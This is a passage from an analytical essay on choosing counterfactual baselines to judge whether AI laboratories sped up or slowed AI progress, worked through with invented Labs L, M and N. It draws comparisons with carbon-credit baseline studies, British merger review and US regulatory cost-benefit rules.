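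A joint baseline is right for anyone who can influence several laboratories at once. A government with authority over all three can delay the milestone by the full 30 months. So can several governments that sign a treaty, or the manufacturer, if all three depend on its chips and it refuses to supply them. Neither the governments nor the manufacturer should be deterred when each laboratory says "removing us would change nothing", because that is true of each laboratory alone but not of all three together. A law that covers only Labs L and M would leave the milestone in month 120.

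The laboratories should use the joint baseline when they negotiate, because an agreement would delay the milestone by 30 months. Each should go back to the single-actor baseline when it considers breaking the agreement. If the other two have stopped and Lab L alone resumes work, the milestone moves 30 months earlier, back to month 120, so Lab L can no longer say that the others would do it anyway.

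## Testing and reporting a verdict

Suppose someone wants to know how the founders' worry about AI changed the date on which Lab L, the invented laboratory, reached the milestone. Without the worry, they might have opened the lab anyway (the different-views baseline) or stayed out, which could have led to any of the other three. An analyst who doesn't know which would have happened can give each a probability:

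| Baseline | Probability | Speed effect | Probability × effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 0.1 | +12 months | +1.2 |
| Dispersal | 0.5 | +3 months | +1.5 |
| Replacement | 0.2 | +1 month | +0.2 |
| Different views | 0.2 | −3 months | −0.6 |
| Together | 1.0 | | +2.3 |

The expected speed effect is 2.3 months, which is not the effect in any of the four worlds. Anyone who reports it should add that there is an 80 per cent chance that the worry brought the milestone forward and a 20 per cent chance that it caused a delay of three months. More than half of the expected effect comes from the vanishing baseline, which has a probability of only 0.1. If the analyst ruled out that baseline and scaled up the other three probabilities to sum to 1, the expected effect would fall to 1.2 months.

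### What would reverse the sign

For a real company, the probabilities would be judgements on which reasonable people differ, so it helps to know how far they would have to move to change the verdict. Only the different-views baseline has a negative effect here. Weighted in their present proportions, the other three average 2.9 / 0.8, or about 3.6 months. The expected effect is zero when:

probability of different views = 3.6 / (3.6 + 3) = 0.55

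Anyone who thinks it more than 55 per cent likely that the founders would have opened Lab L without worrying should conclude that the worry slowed AI down. (This is the threshold for p again. It is slightly above one half because the other possibilities now average more than three months.)

The dates can be wrong too. To cancel the 2.3 months, the error in a single baseline's speed effect would have to be:

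error needed = 2.3 / probability of that baseline

The expected effect would fall to zero with an error of 23 months in the date for vanishing, 11.5 months for replacement or different views, or 4.6 months for dispersal, so the analyst should check the dispersal date first. For example, Lab L's people might have reached the milestone elsewhere in month 118.4 instead of month 123, perhaps because the best engineers joined a faster rival. Ben Cottier's estimate for GPT-3 was uncertain by more than a year, so an error of 4.6 months would not be surprising, and "the worry sped AI up" is a weak verdict on these figures.

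Statisticians have used this kind of test since the argument over smoking. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) recounts how R. A. Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition made people both smoke and get lung cancer. Cornfield and his colleagues replied that smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers, so a predisposition that fully explained the difference would have to be nine times as common among smokers. They didn't need to measure the predisposition, because readers could judge whether it was likely to be that much more common among smokers.

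### When not to average

Averaging is legitimate when we are uncertain about the answer to a single question. The analyst asked what would have happened if the founders had never worried, and each of the four worlds is a possible answer.

Averaging the baselines is a mistake when they belong to different questions. The founders deciding in 2018 whether to open Lab L couldn't choose to stop worrying, so staying out could not have led to the different-views world. If that world is dropped and the other three keep their proportions, the effect of opening the lab is 3.6 months. Someone asking whether the worry made Lab L slower, given that it opened, needs only the different-views figure, −3 months. The average of 2.3 months is wrong for both questions.

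We can tell the cases apart by imagining a witness who knows what would have happened. The witness could tell the analyst which of the four worlds would have come about, and the analyst would then give that world a probability of one. But the witness couldn't tell the analyst whether to ask about the founders' decision or their beliefs. If two people agree on all the facts and still want different weights, they are interested in different questions and should report separate results.

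Even for a single question, the average can leave out what matters. Suppose a safety law comes into force in month 126. The milestone arrives after the law only in the vanishing world, which has a probability of 0.1. Someone who cares whether the law comes first needs that probability, and moving the average from 2.3 months to 2 or 3 would make no difference to them.

### How carbon projects chose their baselines

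A baseline can also be chosen to suit the answer. The best evidence of how this happens comes from forest conservation projects that sell carbon credits. The projects come under the heading of REDD+, short for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. One credit stands for a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the atmosphere. Roughly:

credits = (hectares expected to be cleared without the project − hectares actually cleared) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

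Satellites can show how much forest people cleared, but the developer has to predict how much they would have cleared without the project. The more clearing it predicts, the more credits it can sell. Developers usually measured past deforestation in a reference area, which they chose within certain rules, and projected it forward.

West, Börner and colleagues (2020) checked 12 of these predictions in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*. For each project, they found a weighted combination of other rural properties whose past deforestation matched the project's. They then used deforestation on those properties while the project was running to estimate how much there would have been without it. Only four projects had consistently less deforestation than their matched areas, and only one had a difference too large to be put down to chance.

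This was partly because Brazil began to control deforestation in 2004, and clearing fell sharply across the region. Projects that extrapolated from the earlier years took credit for a decline that would have happened anyway. Comparing AI's pace before and after Lab L opened has the same weakness.

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, repeated the exercise at 26 sites in six other countries and found some evidence of reduced deforestation at six sites. Eighteen of the projects had published enough data to compare their expected credits with real reductions. They had expected to generate up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 6 per cent corresponded to real reductions. West and his colleagues suggested two possible causes that involve no bad faith: developers had predicted badly, and the rules fixed a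 baseline for ten years even if conditions changed. A third possible cause was that some developers had deliberately inflated their baselines to sell more credits.

The rules allowed a wide range of baselines. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, built seven baselines for each of four projects, using methods the certifier had approved. For one project in Brazil, the expected clearing ranged from 363 to 8,713 hectares, and the developer's own figure was 4,547. On average, the highest baseline for a project was more than 14 times the lowest. Of the 28 alternatives, 23 were lower than the baseline the developers had used.

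Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues objected in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (2023) that matched areas are a choice too. They pointed to a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Three of its four matched areas were in savanna woodland, and the fourth was over 600 kilometres away. (The developer's own reference area was about 650 kilometres away, so neither side had found a close comparison.) When they removed one filter from the matching procedure, seven results changed sign. A Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its matched areas to 2,500 hectares more.

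Mitchard and his colleagues also said that the study had compared real reductions with the credits developers predicted, not the smaller number they were eventually issued. Verra, the largest certifier, made a similar complaint about press coverage of this research. Several critics worked for a company that maps forests and one sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections to the matching are specific enough for others to check. Their corrections to the arithmetic make less difference, raising the share of real credits from 6.1 to 9.8 per cent, which is still very low.

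Later work supports part of each side's case. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026), Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. They found that 36 had reduced deforestation, a better record than West's earlier studies suggested, but that the 44 together had claimed 10.7 times the reduction the evaluations justified. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the figure was about four times. The developers' reference areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, both signs of greater danger from loggers and farmers.

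The industry also objected that outside researchers overlook local threats to a forest. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested this using Cornfield's method, comparing a hypothetical missing factor with accessibility, the strongest factor they could measure. Of 23 projects, five had claimed no more than the researchers estimated. A missing factor as strong as accessibility would justify the claims of five more. Even a factor three times as strong would leave six projects with claims that were too high, and the researchers knew of no candidate that strong.

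Certifiers are now replacing these methods with baselines that independent analysts calculate for whole jurisdictions. This leaves much less room to choose a convenient baseline, but it doesn't make it any easier to predict what would have happened otherwise. Teo, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in deforestation emission baseline methodologies and implications for carbon markets*, applied a range of commonly used methods to 2,794 jurisdictions. In the typical jurisdiction, the standard deviation of the resulting baselines was 171 per cent of their average.

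AI has no second history from which to draw matched areas, but anyone estimating a company's effect can copy two safeguards. They can write down the baseline before they work out the answer, preferably with help from someone who has nothing to gain from it. They can also calculate the result for every baseline that a reasonable person might defend. If Lab L's managers publish only the replacement figure of one month, they are doing the same thing as a developer who tries seven baselines and reports the most profitable one. They may do so sincerely, since, as Zarkesh said of Anthropic's staff, people find it hard to accept that work they are proud of might have done harm.

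### Two fields with a prescribed baseline

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviews mergers in Britain. It may consider several scenarios for what would happen without a merger, including one in which competition continues as before. It may choose a different scenario if one of the companies would probably have left the market anyway, most often because it was failing financially.

Suppose Lab M wants to buy Lab L, which would leave Lab N as its only competitor. If competition would otherwise have continued as before, the merger reduces the number of labs from three to two. If Lab L was about to close, there would have been two anyway. But if another buyer would have kept Lab L open, there would still have been three, so the CMA also considers whether there was such a buyer. It used to consider where the failing company's sales would have gone too, but dropped this from the test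 in 2021. Some of the lawyers and economists it consulted had welcomed the proposal to drop it, according to the CMA's *MAGs Summary of consultation responses*. The latest update to the CMA's *Merger assessment guidelines*, in September 2026, replaced only the section on efficiencies.

The merging companies have a reason to say that one of them was going to fail. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission publishes draft revised merger guidelines*, a law firm's summary of proposed rules for the European Union, says that such arguments may decide whether a merger goes ahead. It warns that officials will examine companies' internal documents, past conduct and earlier deals. Internal documents written before a company needed the argument are also the best evidence on whether a rival AI laboratory was about to enter the field.

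Government cost-benefit analysis has a different rule. Under the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance on regulation, an agency compares a proposed regulation with its best assessment of how the world would look without it. That world may differ from today's, because markets change and other regulations take effect. If more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice matters, the agency should consider reporting the results for each.

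The circular also covers the case where an agency is carrying out a law Congress has already passed. Suppose a law on testing AI models will cost companies $100 million whatever the agency does, and the agency's own additions will cost another $10 million. The rule costs $110 million compared with a world without the law, but only $10 million compared with a world that has the law without the additions. The larger figure is for judging Congress and the agency together and the smaller one is for judging the agency, so it would make no sense to average them.

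| | Merger control | Cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| What officials compare | The world with and without one merger | The world with and without one regulation |
| What the rule settles | Competition as before is one standard scenario, and a failing company is a recognised exception | The comparison is with a forecast, which allows for other changes |
| What officials still have to judge | Whether the company would really have closed, and who else might have bought it | How markets and other rules would have developed |

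In both fields, officials judge a single decision, usually before anybody carries it out, so they know the point at which the two histories diverge. Nobody asks the CMA what the economy would be like if one of the companies had never existed. These rules can handle a question like "Should Anthropic release this model in January?" They don't cover "Has Anthropic been good for the world?", so anyone who asks that has to supply everything the rules would otherwise provide.

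### A form for reporting

Anyone who publishes an estimate can supply the missing details in eight short entries. For the decision to open Lab L, they might be:

| Entry | Example for Lab L |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To judge the founders' decision to open the laboratory |
| Unit | The whole laboratory, without its founders' earlier work |
| Divergence point | January 2018, when the founders fall out just before opening |
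| Outcome | The date of the later milestone, which is month 120 in the actual world |
| Baseline | Dispersal, in which the people and funders work on AI elsewhere |
| Replacement share | 0.75 of a gross effect of 12 months |
| Range | +3 months, or from +1 (replacement) to +12 (vanishing) |
| What would reverse the sign | Lab L's staff joining a rival that reaches the milestone before month 120 |

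An estimate of the conduct effect needs its own form, because the outcome and probably the replacement share will be different. The two effects can be weighed against each other only if both forms have the same purpose, unit, divergence point and baseline.

The form also helps us read other people's claims. When Amodei compares the risk from AI with what it would be if Anthropic didn't exist, we can fill in the unit and the outcome but not the divergence point or the baseline. That doesn't make him wrong, but we would want to ask him about both before agreeing or disagreeing.

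### Signs of a bad claim

The most serious fault is to use one baseline for the harms and another for the benefits. Suppose Lab L's safety work cuts the risk from AI by 15 per cent compared with a world where the lab, its people and its money are gone. It cuts the risk by only 2 per cent compared with a world where another organisation takes the lab's place, because the replacement would have done most of the same work. If an extra 18 months would halve the risk, as in the earlier illustration, these cuts are worth 4.2 and 0.5 months of delay.

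| Baseline for speed | Baseline for safety | Speed-up | Value of safety work | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | Vanishing | 12 months | 4.2 months | 7.8 months of harm |
| Replacement | Replacement | 1 month | 0.5 months | 0.5 months of harm |
| Replacement | Vanishing | 1 month | 4.2 months | 3.2 months of benefit |
| Vanishing | Replacement | 12 months | 0.5 months | 11.5 months of harm |

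Lab L does harm on either baseline if the analyst uses the same one throughout. The third row shows the result a defender gets by switching baselines, and the fourth shows the result a critic gets by doing so.

Speed and safety can have different replacement shares, as long as both shares are possible in the same world. The defender's version fails this condition because it assumes that a replacement would have built the models but leaves out the safety work that the same replacement would have done.

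The switch is harder to notice when the divergence point changes. Someone could defend OpenAI by saying that Google would have released a chatbot a few months after ChatGPT anyway, and then credit OpenAI with all its safety research since 2015. The first claim compares our world with one that splits off in 2022, by which time OpenAI had already done much of that research. If the comparison starts in 2015, the research counts, but so does whatever OpenAI did that led Google to have a chatbot ready.

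It is another bad sign if the speaker gives a baseline only after somebody objects, especially if the baseline changes with each objection. It is also a bad sign if the speaker relies on a replacement they can't name.

A final test is to ask the person making the claim what evidence would change their mind about its direction. A defender of Lab L might say they would give up the replacement baseline if the investor's papers from 2018 showed no interest in any other team. But their claim doesn't rest on those papers if they would answer that finding by saying some other investor was bound to turn up, and would say the same about every investor after that.
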